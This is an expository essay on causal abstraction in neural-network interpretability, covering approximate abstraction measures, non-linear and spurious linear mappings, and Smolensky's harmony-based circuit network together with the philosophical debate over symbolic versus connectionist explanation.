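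A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another also got a perfect score. The two sentences differed in one word, and the algorithm had a variable for whether the word in the first sentence entails the word in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But that variable consisted of two separate parts, one for each word, so the perfect score did not show that the model had already worked out the relation between them. In the pair-comparison network, the variable for "same" could not be split into one part for each object.

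Geiger, Harding and Icard define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after a permitted translation. A translation replaces the network's variables with new ones from which the originals can always be recovered. The definition does not specify which translations to permit.

They also show how odd a translation can be. Suppose that in a circuit, D1 compares the first pair, D2 computes the answer to the whole task directly from the four inputs, and the output copies D2. D1 then has no effect on the output. Define B1 as D1, and define B2 as 1 when D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. B2 is then 1 exactly when the second pair matches, and the output is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. Under this translation, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. But setting B1 to 0 without changing B2 requires fixing D1 at 0 and giving D2 a new rule,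 which makes it 1 exactly when the second pair differs. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't carry out the three steps.

### Inputs other than 0 and 1

The thirteen-variable network accepts any real numbers as inputs but gives the wrong output for some of them. The value before the last ReLU equals 0.01 times the larger difference minus 1.99 times the smaller one. If only one pair differs, the smaller difference is zero and the value is positive, which is correct. If both pairs differ, the value should not be positive, but it is whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. For example, with *a* = 1000 and *b* = 1, the value is 10 − 1.99 = 8.01, so the network wrongly outputs "not alike".

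The three-step algorithm therefore matches the network only on a limited domain. If whole numbers from 0 to 100 represent the objects, no difference is more than 100 times another nonzero difference, and the algorithm remains exact. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 would move the boundary from 199 to 1,999. No positive ε removes the boundary, and the network stops working when ε is zero.

Another rule fits the network on all real inputs: answer "alike" if the larger difference is at most 199 times the smaller. When both pairs match, the rule gives "alike" because 0 is at most 199 times 0. When only one pair matches, it doesn't, because no positive number is at most 199 times 0. The rule compares only the sizes of the two differences, so it needs no separate test for sameness; a matching pair is a pair whose difference is zero.

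When the inputs are 0 or 1, the network implements both algorithms, because every difference has size 0 or 1 and recording only whether a pair differs loses no information. With real inputs, replacing a difference of 1 with a difference of 1000 does not change the three-step algorithm's answer, since both count as "different", but it changes the network's answer if the other difference is 1. So over the real numbers, the network implements the comparison of sizes and matches the three-step algorithm only approximately.

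### Average scores and worst cases

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so it is poorly suited to describing networks that nearly fit. Beckers and Halpern, who set out the exact theory in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), acknowledged there that in most real settings the mappings between levels are only approximately correct. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern replaced the required equality with a distance. The error of an abstraction is the largest distance, over all inputs and permitted interventions, between the detailed model's translated result and the simple model's result. If the error is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction, and α = 0 gives the exact definition.

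Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the user, because researchers care about different things. For a yes-or-no answer, the natural distance is 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement. The worst-case error is then 1 whether the network fails on one input or on all of them. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define versions that average over inputs or give the probability of a large error. They also account for how likely different interventions are. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to make one corner extremely hot and the rest freezing, even if the average is 70°F.

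Researchers who study networks mostly use interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in both. Establishing this requires testing every intervention, but in practice people test a sample. *Causal Abstraction* treats the score as one of many measures of approximation, each of which needs a distance, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic such as the average.

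The choice of probabilities can affect the measured accuracy more than the network does. Suppose the numbers 0, 1 and 1000 stand for three objects, and a researcher replaces the first pair's hidden state in the thirteen-variable network with its state on another random input. If the three objects are equally common, the network disagrees with the three-step algorithm in 16 cases out of 81, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. If the object 1000 appears only once in a thousand draws, the accuracy rises to 99.8 per cent. The worst-case error is 1, the maximum, in both cases. Beckers and colleagues, in one of their versions, instead choose the most damaging intervention and average over inputs. When the object 1000 is rare, that intervention gives the first pair a difference of 1000, and the network is then wrong on about half of all inputs. The same network, on the same mix of objects, therefore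 has an error of 0.2 per cent, about 50 per cent or the maximum, depending on whether one averages over both interventions and inputs, over inputs alone, or over neither.

The task becomes trivial if a researcher draws the four inputs at random from all the numbers between 0 and 1, because exact matches then practically never occur and "alike" is always the right answer. The network gets about one case in 150 wrong on such inputs, while always answering "alike" would produce no errors.

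An average can also hide the size of individual errors. *Causal Abstraction* compares ordinary addition with a coarser model that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten before adding. The coarse model misses any carry from the last digits, and its total is then 10 lower than the correct sum rounded down to a multiple of ten. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5, although each individual error is either 0 or 10.

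### A network that nearly fits

Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that follows the three-step algorithm except on one pair of objects. Although these two objects differ, they put the network into the internal state that it otherwise enters only when the second pair matches, so it gives the wrong answer. They conclude that, strictly speaking, the network implements a slightly different algorithm, in which B2 has the same exception, instead of the three-step algorithm.

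They also give reasons why the imperfect description might explain more. If the network belongs to a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects for it, the three-step algorithm describes what the system is moving towards. The algorithm is also simpler, and habitually ascribing simple algorithms may lead to better predictions.

Another reason to prefer the less accurate algorithm is that we need it if we want to explain the wrong answer by saying that the network mistook two different objects for the same one. That explanation assumes that the internal state represents sameness, and on many accounts a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Under the algorithm with the exception built in, the state means "same, or this one odd pair", so it is never mistaken.

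These reasons apply to an isolated exception, but not to the thirteen-variable network on real inputs. There the exact rule, that the larger difference is at most 199 times the smaller, is about as short as the three-step algorithm and predicts every answer. No internal state misrepresents a pair, either. When the differences are 1000 and 1, the first hidden layer correctly shows that both pairs differ, and the error arises only when later units combine the two results. The best argument for the three-step description is that the designers built the network to carry it out. That establishes what the network ought to do, but the rule about sizes is better for predicting its answers.

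### When every algorithm fits

The strict verdict depends on which translations are permitted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if all of them are, a network implements any algorithm whatever for its task, under five conditions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as one can list all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
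- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, the mapping can work like a lookup table. Each hidden state comes from only one input, so the mapping can assign it whatever value the algorithm's variable would have on that input. At least one hidden state leads to each output, so the mapping can translate every intervention into a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

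The theorem does not apply to the thirteen-variable network, because its first pair produces the same hidden state, (0, 0), whether both objects are 0 or both are 1. The first object's value can't be recovered from that state, so no mapping can match the network's hidden layers to an algorithm that keeps a copy of the first object as an intermediate step. Larger networks usually lose less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely map different inputs to different hidden states, assuming unlimited numerical precision.

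The theorem also doesn't change the conclusion about the near miss. The theorem's mappings leave inputs and outputs unchanged, so a network that gives even one wrong answer doesn't exactly implement the algorithm under any of them. But the theorem does remove the means of choosing between algorithms that give the same answers, and researchers look inside networks largely to make that choice.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such mappings in practice. They trained a three-layer network on the pair-comparison task, with four numbers for each object. With rotations, the score for the three-step algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer. With flexible non-linear mappings, it was nearly perfect in every layer and exceeded 80 per cent even in networks with random weights. However, an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step scored about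 50 per cent with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their mappings.

The next experiment used language models and a task about names. A text mentions Juana and Kristi, then describes Kristi giving something to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. An untrained model has no procedure for finding the right name, so the mapping must have supplied it.

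One response is to permit only linear mappings, such as rotations. This is partly justified because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. If a variable lies along a direction in the hidden state, the next layer can extract it in one step. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues studied, the score under linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mappings scored almost perfectly throughout.

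But researchers who adopt this restriction are assuming an answer to an open question about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses. The strictest is that individual neurons are the natural variables. If that were generally true, researchers could group neurons, as in the thirteen-variable network, without using rotations. Much of the evidence for it is indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons. The linear hypothesis is that directions are the natural variables, and a neuron is only a special case of a direction. The non-linear hypothesis is that information may lie along curves or in more complicated shapes, which rotations would miss. Intervention tests can't easily decide among the three, because researchers already assume one of them when they fix the mappings a test permits. The experimenters lean towards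 the linear hypothesis because of the evidence from the names task, but say that they cannot justify this formally.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that implementation is easy to achieve if all translations are permitted, but they keep the broad definition because an abstraction of this kind still provides control. For each change to the algorithm, the mapping specifies a change to the network with the same effect. They deny, however, that every true claim of implementation explains much. People usually want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour they have already seen. Suppose a child has compared pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she is following the three-step algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows. A mapping that works like a lookup table explains little because it doesn't support such predictions.

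The names task supports this. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, it scored low. Generalisation also seems a better requirement than linearity, because one can test it without first deciding how networks store information. But the new inputs must differ in kind from the old ones, because the flexible mappings in these experiments often worked on unseen examples of the same kind, even in networks with random weights.

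### Pathways the network does not use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how linear mappings can also mislead, by making unrelated parts of a network look like one variable. For example, someone could take a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. If the neuron has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before, but a linear mapping can still make the neuron appear to control the verb.

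A small calculation shows how a neuron that does nothing can appear to control the verb. Let *g* be the new neuron's activation, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let *n* be the quantity that decides the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. We can replace these with two new variables, *u* = *g* and *v* = *n* − 2*g*, without losing information, because *n* = *v* + 2*u*. For a sentence about one man, *g* and *n* are both −1, so *v* is 1. If we change *u* to 1, its value from a sentence about a woman, and leave *v* alone, *n* becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and the model switches from "is" to "are". *n* changed only because we held *v* fixed while changing *g*. The idle comparison D1 came to look like a step of the three-step algorithm in the same way.

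Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear mapping exists whenever one direction in a layer separates the inputs by some feature, another direction steers the output, and the inputs are far enough apart along the first direction relative to their spread. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. They then found such mappings in real models. In Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb's number. This result does little harm by itself, because nobody would propose that English grammar works this way.

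A second case is more worrying, because the spurious variable looks like one that researchers expected to find. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and researchers developing an interpretability benchmark had proposed that it might have an internal variable for carrying the one. Researchers using rotations had failed to find it, but interventions worked with the slightly more flexible mapping. 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so moving the supposed carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. But the same method could also link the carry information to changes by amounts other than ten, which no carry would produce.

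The positions of the inputs in the hidden state gave further evidence. In genuine subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lie in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. In the spurious cases, the two kinds of input lie side by side in a region where the output doesn't change, and only the intervention moves them into regions where it does.

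Removing a variable also tests whether the network uses it. With *h*1 and *h*2 fixed at zero, the thirteen-variable network gets half of the sixteen binary inputs wrong. Fixing D1 in the circuit with the idle comparison changes none of the answers. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that contained Llama's supposed carry variable, its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average, so the loss was slightly larger than for random dimensions, but far too small if the variable were the only mechanism that carries digits. The researchers caution that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the test is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not rely on this variable. The model may still represent the carry in some non-linear form that the mapping missed.

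## A network that answers questions about an electric circuit

A symbolic description can fit a network perfectly under ideal conditions even if no part of the network carries out the rules in the description. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives the example of a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit. Its answers obey the laws of physics when the question has exactly one answer and the network has unlimited time. Smolensky argued that symbolic rules describe such networks much as Newton's mechanics describes a world that really follows quantum mechanics.

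### Seven quantities and five laws

Riley and Smolensky (1984) first described the network in *A Parallel Model of Sequential Problem Solving*. The circuit consists of a battery and two resistors, *R*1 and *R*2, connected in series. In a typical question, *R*2 goes up while *R*1 and the battery's voltage *V* stay the same, and the network must determine what happens to the current *I* and to the voltages *V*1 and *V*2 across the resistors.

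Someone who knows the physics can reason in steps. The total resistance *R* goes up, so the current goes down. Because *R*1 has not changed, a smaller current means a lower voltage across it. The two voltages must still add up to the battery's, so *V*2 goes up.

The circuit has seven quantities, and each can go up, go down or stay the same. Five laws connect them. The two resistances add up to *R*, the two voltages add up to *V*, and Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) holds for each resistor and for the whole circuit. Each law involves three quantities and allows 13 of the 27 possible combinations of changes in them. For example, Ohm's law rules out a voltage that falls while the current rises and the resistance stays the same.

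The network has two layers. The first has 14 feature units, two for each quantity. One is +1 if the quantity changes and −1 if it doesn't, and the other is +1 if the quantity goes up and −1 if it goes down. The second layer has 65 units, one for each combination that a law allows. Smolensky calls these units knowledge atoms. An atom is either active or inactive, and its connections specify the feature values in its combination. Riley and Smolensky set all the connections by hand.

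Each connection is a soft constraint. It favours states in which an active atom and a feature agree, but other connections can outweigh it. A hard rule, in contrast, has consequences whatever the other rules are.

### Maximizing harmony

Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, measures how well a state of the network satisfies all the constraints together. He calls this quantity harmony. For the circuit network, it is

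*H* = Σ *a* (*m*/*n* − κ),

where the sum runs over all the atoms. For each atom, *a* is 1 if the atom is active and 0 if it isn't, *n* is the number of features it is connected to, and *m* is the number of those features that agree with it minus the number that disagree. The threshold κ determines how good a match must be before activating the atom raises the harmony. (The general formula also multiplies each term by the atom's strength, which is 1 for every atom here.)

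When κ is 0.75, an active atom that matches perfectly adds 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to the harmony. An active atom that mismatches one of its six features adds 4/6 − 0.75, or about −0.08, so the harmony is higher if that atom stays inactive. The table compares two answers to the question above, the correct one and a wrong one that differs only in the current. Only the perfectly matching atoms are active in both.

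| Law | Correct answer | Current up instead of down |
|---|---|---|
| Resistances add up | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Voltages add up | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ohm's law for *R*1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ohm's law for *R*2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ohm's law for the circuit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total harmony | 1.25 | 0.75 |

A state can perfectly match at most one atom for each law, so 1.25 is the maximum. Smolensky proves that whenever a question has exactly one correct answer, that answer has the highest harmony.

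The network searches for this state by changing one randomly chosen unit at a time, while the features that the question specifies stay fixed. A unit usually takes the value that gives more harmony but sometimes takes the other, and the temperature, *T*, controls how often. If the search runs long enough at a fixed temperature, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(*H*/*T*). The two states in the table differ in harmony by 0.5, so the correct one is 1.13 times as probable as the wrong one at a temperature of 4, 7.4 times as probable at 0.25, and about 22,000 times as probable at 0.05.

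Riley and Smolensky gradually lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.25 while raising κ to 0.75. Each unit had about 500 chances to change. In 30 runs on the question about *R*2, the network answered correctly 28 times.

They also averaged the feature values over the 30 runs to see when each quantity settled. The order was *R*, *I*, *V*1, *V*2, the same as in the step-by-step reasoning above. A production system, a program made of if-then rules, draws its conclusions in this order because each rule needs the result of the one before. The network has no built-in order, but the values in the question stay fixed, so the quantities that depend on them most directly settle first and then help to settle the rest.

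### Questions without a right answer

Smolensky first considers the ideal case, in which the question has one answer and the search has unlimited time. The network then always ends in the state of highest harmony, and five hard laws describe its answers exactly, as if they were stored inside it. But the network works by satisfying many soft constraints at once, and this becomes visible in its behavior as soon as conditions are less than ideal.

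Suppose that in the question *R*1 stays the same, *V*1 goes up and *I* goes down. This contradicts Ohm's law, so no state can reach a harmony of 1.25. The best states break that one law and satisfy the other four, for a harmony of 1.00. In one of them, *R*2, *V*2, *R* and *V* all go up. The harmony function favours this answer over those that break more laws. Classical logic can't rank the answers, because the question contradicts the five laws and anything follows from a contradiction.

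A question can also give too little information. If *R*1 goes up, *R*2 goes down and *V* stays the same, the total resistance might rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the sizes of the changes. Each possibility fits all five laws and has the maximum harmony. The network selects one, and may select another on the next run. *V*1 goes up and *V*2 goes down in all three, so the network gets those two changes right whichever possibility it selects.

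As the network is given less time, its chance of ending in a state with less than the highest harmony rises gradually. The five laws don't allow such answers and can't be used to predict how common they will be. The harmony function and the cooling schedule together determine their probability. Smolensky compares the network to a quantum system that looks Newtonian under the right conditions. Outside those conditions, one can see that "it's really been a quantum system all along".

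The laws are nevertheless more explicit in this network than the comparison suggests, because Riley and Smolensky derived the atoms from them. The network contains each law as a list of 13 permitted cases, much as a table of sums contains addition. Unlike a general rule, such a list can lose a single case. Without the atom for "*V*1 down, *I* down, *R*1 the same", the correct answer to the original question ties with two wrong answers at a harmony of 1.00. In one wrong answer both voltages stay the same, and in the other *V*1 rises and *V*2 falls. The network would still find the right current but would choose the voltages at random. Questions in which *V*1 and *I* both go up would be unaffected.

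The network only partly met Riley and Smolensky's expectation that it would survive the loss of a rule better than a production system does. They expected this because several atoms influence each conclusion. They also acknowledged a larger weakness, which is that the network works for only one circuit. It needs three copies of Ohm's law because it cannot apply one law to different resistors. It therefore obeys Ohm's law in only a small part of the cases the law covers.

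### Limitivism

Smolensky generalised from examples like this one to the relation between symbolic theories and networks. He compared it with other possible relations between a detailed theory and a simpler one. If the detailed theory *implements* the simpler one, the simpler one describes the system exactly at its own level, as a program in a high-level language exactly describes a computer running it. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks containing symbols would implement symbolic theories in this way. At the other extreme, the two theories have no systematic relation and the simpler one explains nothing, which is how eliminativists see symbolic theories of the mind.

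Smolensky favoured an intermediate relation, which he called *refinement*. It holds when the detailed theory implies that the simpler one is approximately true in certain circumstances. The simpler theory can then approximately explain what happens in those circumstances. For most phenomena, he said, it is the only explanation anyone will have, because the detailed calculation is too hard. Engineers use Newton's mechanics to design bridges for the same reason.

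He named this position limitivism because the symbolic theory becomes exact as certain properties of the network approach a limit, and because the theory of the network shows the limits within which the symbolic theory can be trusted. Researchers were still testing the thesis in 2026 on networks that encode lists and sentences.

In his account of limitivism, Smolensky distinguished intuition, such as an expert's immediate sense that the current will fall, from the conscious use of rules, such as a beginner's step-by-step work with Ohm's law. He thought symbolic rules describe intuition only roughly but describe conscious rule-following quite well, because the rules themselves are part of that process.

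He sketched how a network could follow rules in this second way. Suppose it can process language and store sentences as patterns of activity. One pattern might represent "if the resistance goes up and the voltage stays the same, conclude that the current goes down". When a situation matches the first half of the rule, the network's memory completes the pattern, and the language-processing part carries out the second half. With practice, the network's connections come to produce the answer directly, before the slower process retrieves a rule.

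A conventional computer interprets rules exactly, applying a rule if and only if its condition holds. The network would interpret rules approximately, because its memory retrieves whichever rule fits the situation best, even if none fits well, and context can influence which rule that is. Smolensky saw this as an advantage in tasks such as finding a mathematical proof, where intuition could suggest steps and the rule interpreter could check them. In 1988 he could not build such a network, and he acknowledged that hardly any existing networks interpreted rules.

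### Which limit?

In physics, Newton's mechanics emerges, roughly, in the limit where masses become very large and speeds very small. For networks, Smolensky listed several limits: the number of units or the strength of connections goes to infinity, the time for searching or learning goes to infinity, and the overlap between stored patterns goes to zero. A network may be close to one of these limits and far from another.

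In the circuit network, 79 units are enough for the correct answer to have the highest harmony, so the network does not need infinitely many. It does need good matching, which Smolensky calls the perfect-matching limit, but any κ between 2/3 and 1 is enough. κ cannot equal 1, because perfect matches would then add nothing to the harmony, and the correct answer would have no more harmony than a state with every atom inactive. Similarly, the network that compares pairs worked for small values of ε but not for zero.

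The most important limit here is time, and the temperature has to fall slowly towards zero. A search at zero temperature never accepts a change that lowers the harmony, so it can get stuck, for example at the wrong answer in the table. Changing the current from up to down would be a step towards the right answer, but it would first break the match with the active atom for *R*2 and lower the harmony by a third. No other change to a single unit raises the harmony either. The network can escape only through randomness, and in a finite amount of time there is always some chance that it won't.

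Other claims in Smolensky's theory also rely on the idealization of infinitely many units. In the circuit network, the first two quantities settle at about the temperature at which the specific heat, a measure borrowed from physics, peaks sharply. In physics such a peak is a sign of a phase transition, like water freezing. Phase transitions strictly occur only in infinitely large systems, so the network's behavior can only resemble one. *Schemata*, bundles of knowledge about typical things such as kitchens or birthday parties, are approximations too. Smolensky treats a schema as an average over many atoms, and the average becomes a better description as the number of atoms grows. He warned that this number is far below the 10²³ particles in a piece of ordinary matter, so schemata describe thinking much more roughly than thermodynamics describes gases.

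So the claim that "the symbolic theory holds in the limit" is indefinite until one specifies the limit. For the circuit network, one can specify it and prove the claim. One can also state the conditions for this limit without referring to the answers the network is supposed to give, so this appeal to ideal conditions avoids the circularity that Kripke found in the case of calculators. For the mind or a large trained network, limitivists would have to show that there is a limit in which the symbolic theory is exact, and that the system is close enough to it.

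### Idealization

A theory that assumes unlimited time is an idealization, and philosophers of science disagree about what such deliberate falsehoods are for. In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), Ernan McMullin described simplifications that scientists make to get started and can later remove, such as ignoring air resistance when studying falling bodies. McMullin thought that if a model keeps improving when scientists correct it in ways the model suggests, this is a reason to believe it has the real structure roughly right.

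Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), distinguished this kind from minimalist idealization, in which a model contains only the factors that make a difference to what it explains. Michael Strevens defended a minimalist view in *Depth* (2008). Simple models of gases assume that molecules never collide. According to Strevens, this false assumption indicates that collisions make no difference to the relation between pressure and volume, so nothing would be gained by removing it. Angela Potochnik went further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She argued that scientists keep many idealizations permanently, even when the neglected factors matter, because the aim of science is understanding, and people with limited minds understand the world by picking out particular patterns in it.

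The symbolic description of the circuit network only partly fits McMullin's account. We can remove the assumption of unlimited time by putting in the real cooling schedule, but this gives us the harmony function and the random search instead of a better set of circuit laws. The function and the search do not apply rules one after another. We cannot tell from the five laws how to correct them, so by McMullin's standard their success is weak evidence that anything in the network resembles a chain of inferences.

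Whether the description is a good minimal model depends on what we want to explain. The order in which the units changed made no difference to the 28 correct answers, since many orders lead to the same state. The five laws and the question explain why the network's answer was that the current falls, and a list of all the unit changes would only obscure this. In the two runs that went wrong, the details of the search affected the answers, so a model that leaves them out cannot explain those answers.

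Potochnik's account best explains why people would keep the symbolic description even if they could calculate everything from the network. It also fits Smolensky's practice of describing the same kind of network in terms of if-then rules, schemata and activation spreading between concepts. He remarked that these descriptions have no formal unity, which he expected of approximations that capture different aspects of one system. This is similar to Weisberg's third kind of idealization, in which scientists use several incompatible models because no single one serves all their purposes.

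Whether an idealized description is true depends on what it is used to claim, and people can use the same five laws to make different claims. Smolensky proved that the network's answers would satisfy the laws if the question had one answer and the network had unlimited time. Its actual answers do not always satisfy them, though the network was right in 28 of the 30 runs. A third claim is that the network infers the current from the total resistance, as a production system does. This is a claim about causes, and an intervention can test it.

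The production system infers the total resistance from *R*1 and *R*2 alone, before it infers the current, so forcing the current to go up would not change its conclusion about the total resistance. In the network, influence runs in both directions. If *I* is held at "up" and the original question is otherwise unchanged, a state in which the total resistance goes down has as much harmony as the best state in which it goes up, because the first fits Ohm's law for the circuit and the second fits the sum of the resistances. The chain of rules gives the right conclusions in the right order, but it is not a causal abstraction of the network, even approximately.

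### Competence without rules

Smolensky called the ideal case the network's competence and its actual behaviour its performance, terms that come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In Chomsky's account, competence is knowledge that speakers use whenever they speak, and they make errors because other factors, such as tiredness, interfere.

The circuit network's competence is the function from questions to answers that it computes in the limit, not a part of the mechanism that produces the answers. Wrong answers don't come from applying that function imperfectly. The performance theory describes how the units change from moment to moment, and it covers both right and wrong answers. Smolensky compared the competence and the performance theory with Kepler's laws, which give the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Newton's laws, which describe the forces that keep the planets moving along them.

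In notes for his draft commentary *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987) wrote that Smolensky's distinction between competence and performance did not seem to be the linguist's, and that Smolensky seemed to have two levels of describing performance in mind. This is a fair point about the word "competence", but it leaves Smolensky's theory intact. The difference does matter when we infer what is inside a system from its competence. If competence is knowledge that a speaker uses, a good theory of it tells us about part of the mechanism, but many different mechanisms could have the same competence if it is only a function that the system approaches in the limit.

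In *Connectionism, Competence, and Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Andy Clark wrote that a theory of competence describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem but leaves open which of several procedures carries it out. Classical cognitive scientists expected the actual processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of that theory. In Smolensky's alternative, which Clark called Newtonian, the classical theory correctly describes an idealized part of the network's behaviour, but that behaviour doesn't come from the network containing the knowledge that the theory sets out.

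Clark contrasted this with what he called a rogue model, in which there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them actually contains the knowledge in the competence theory. An example would be a physics student who senses that the current will fall and then checks this against a memorised formula. The student's considered answers may match those of someone who relies only on intuition, so we cannot tell from the answers alone which of Clark's two models applies.

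The circuit network is a fairly clear Newtonian case. One could object that it has tacit knowledge of Ohm's law in its atoms, since they contain information about every permitted case. But if tacit knowledge of a law requires a single state responsible for every inference that depends on the law, the network doesn't have it, because each case has its own atom and can be lost separately.

### Do the symbols exist?

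In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, the philosopher Stich drew a more radical conclusion than Smolensky did. He accepted for the sake of argument that networks would prove more accurate than symbolic models of the mind across a wide range of phenomena. The symbolic theories would then be only approximately right, and only in limited conditions, so strictly speaking they would be false. Stich argued that the mental symbols these theories describe would probably not exist.

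Stich's main analogy was caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier and others believed heat to be. The theory of caloric led to good explanations and increasingly accurate predictions, until physicists replaced it with the theory that heat is the motion of molecules and concluded that caloric didn't exist. Stich recognised that false theories can be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but nobody says Copernicus showed that Ptolemy's planets didn't exist. So concluding that something doesn't exist because the theory about it is only approximately true requires a further premise, that nothing in the new theory is similar enough to the old entity to count as the same thing. Stich knew of no accepted test for this and called it a matter of judgment.

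Stich compared symbols to caloric because of how networks store information. In a symbolic model, ceasing to believe that a hippie touched a debutante means adding a "not" to a separately stored sentence. When a network learns to give the new answer, many of its weights usually change a little, and no identifiable group of units stands for the sentence before or after the change. Stich found nothing in networks like symbols, which are discrete and can be added, removed and rearranged.

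Smolensky replied that Stich had drawn a strange lesson from the history of heat. Even if the theory of molecular motion did away with caloric, it vindicated thermodynamics, the large-scale theory of heat, and gave it a firmer basis. He admitted that symbols would turn out to be less solid than the classical theory supposed. He wrote that this often happens when scientists explain one theory by another, as when rigid bodies look less solid in quantum mechanics.

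Each of them is right about a different point. Carnot worked out an early form of the second law of thermodynamics while believing that heat was a fluid called caloric, and physicists later rejected caloric but kept the law. Similarly, symbolic laws can hold approximately in the limit even if symbols do not exist. Smolensky's reply defends the laws but does not show that symbols exist.

In the circuit network, the symbol "current down" has an obvious counterpart in two units whose values mean just that, but the if-then rules have no such counterpart. Because each pair of units stands for a concept from a physics textbook, Stich's argument about scattered information does not apply to them, and the example illustrates only half of Smolensky's theory. He held that the units in a realistic model of intuition stand for features much finer than ordinary concepts.

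Smolensky's other example, a cup of coffee, fits the theory better. He imagined a network that represents a cup with coffee by many small features, such as a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves a pattern for coffee, but doing the same for a can or a tree with coffee leaves a different one. The network therefore has a family of similar patterns for coffee rather than a single one, and it is unclear whether that family counts as a symbol.

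The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, in a commentary published with the article, doubted that such half-symbols could explain anything. They argued that if the parts of a representation help determine what the network does, the network implements a symbolic system. Otherwise, the symbolic theory merely gets the outputs right, and its explanations are "fantasy". Smolensky answered that they had overlooked approximate explanations. Because the coffee patterns resemble one another, they have similar effects in different contexts, almost as identical symbols would.

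This answer is coherent, and experiments can help settle the dispute. One could move a coffee pattern from one context to another and measure how far its effects differ from those of an exact symbol. The circuit network shows that the answer may vary within a single system. Its representation of the current would pass such a test for symbols, but its supposed chain of rules fails a similar test for rules.

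Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton, also philosophers, thought that Smolensky had conceded too much in treating symbolic and network theories as rivals. A person can enter a contract by signing a piece of paper, and the contract is as real as the signature. In the same way, a brain might manipulate symbols by doing what a network does. They added that one can identify a system by an ideal it doesn't fully meet, so imperfect performance doesn't rule out a symbolic system. Smolensky could not see how the analogy would work. A signature has the effects of a contract because people recognise it and act accordingly, but nothing inside a network seems to recognise patterns of activity as symbols.

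Another philosopher, Robert Van Gulick, questioned a premise that Smolensky and Stich shared, that an exact theory exists at the level of the network. Real neurons probably match any formal model, even a connectionist one, only approximately. If a theory's inexactness showed that its entities don't exist, it would count against units and weights as well as symbols. Van Gulick thought it more important to ask which level yields the most useful generalisations. Smolensky agreed that this matters, but insisted that researchers also need to know which level has the exact theory, because it affects what they build. Someone who expects networks to implement symbolic programs will look for ways to reproduce each symbolic operation exactly. Smolensky wanted researchers to ask instead which aspects of human behaviour a symbolic program captures, which it misses, and whether a network could account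 for both.

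## Networks that recognize strings and match brackets

Riley and Smolensky built the circuit's laws into their network by hand. When a network learns from examples, nobody knows in advance whether its internal states will correspond to those of a symbolic algorithm. Researchers often study this with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, because they already know at least one correct algorithm for the task.

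The simplest algorithm for recognizing strings is a finite-state machine. It reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the machine accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It switches state at every 1 and stays put at every 0. Computer scientists call a language regular if some finite-state machine recognizes it.

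In a bracket language, every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so ([]){} belongs to the language and ([)] doesn't. The depth at any point is the number of open brackets. If the depth is unlimited, no finite-state machine recognises the language, because it would have to store an unlimited number of open brackets. A maximum depth makes the language regular, but the machine needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets. With 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, that comes to about 11 trillion states.

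### Grouping similar states

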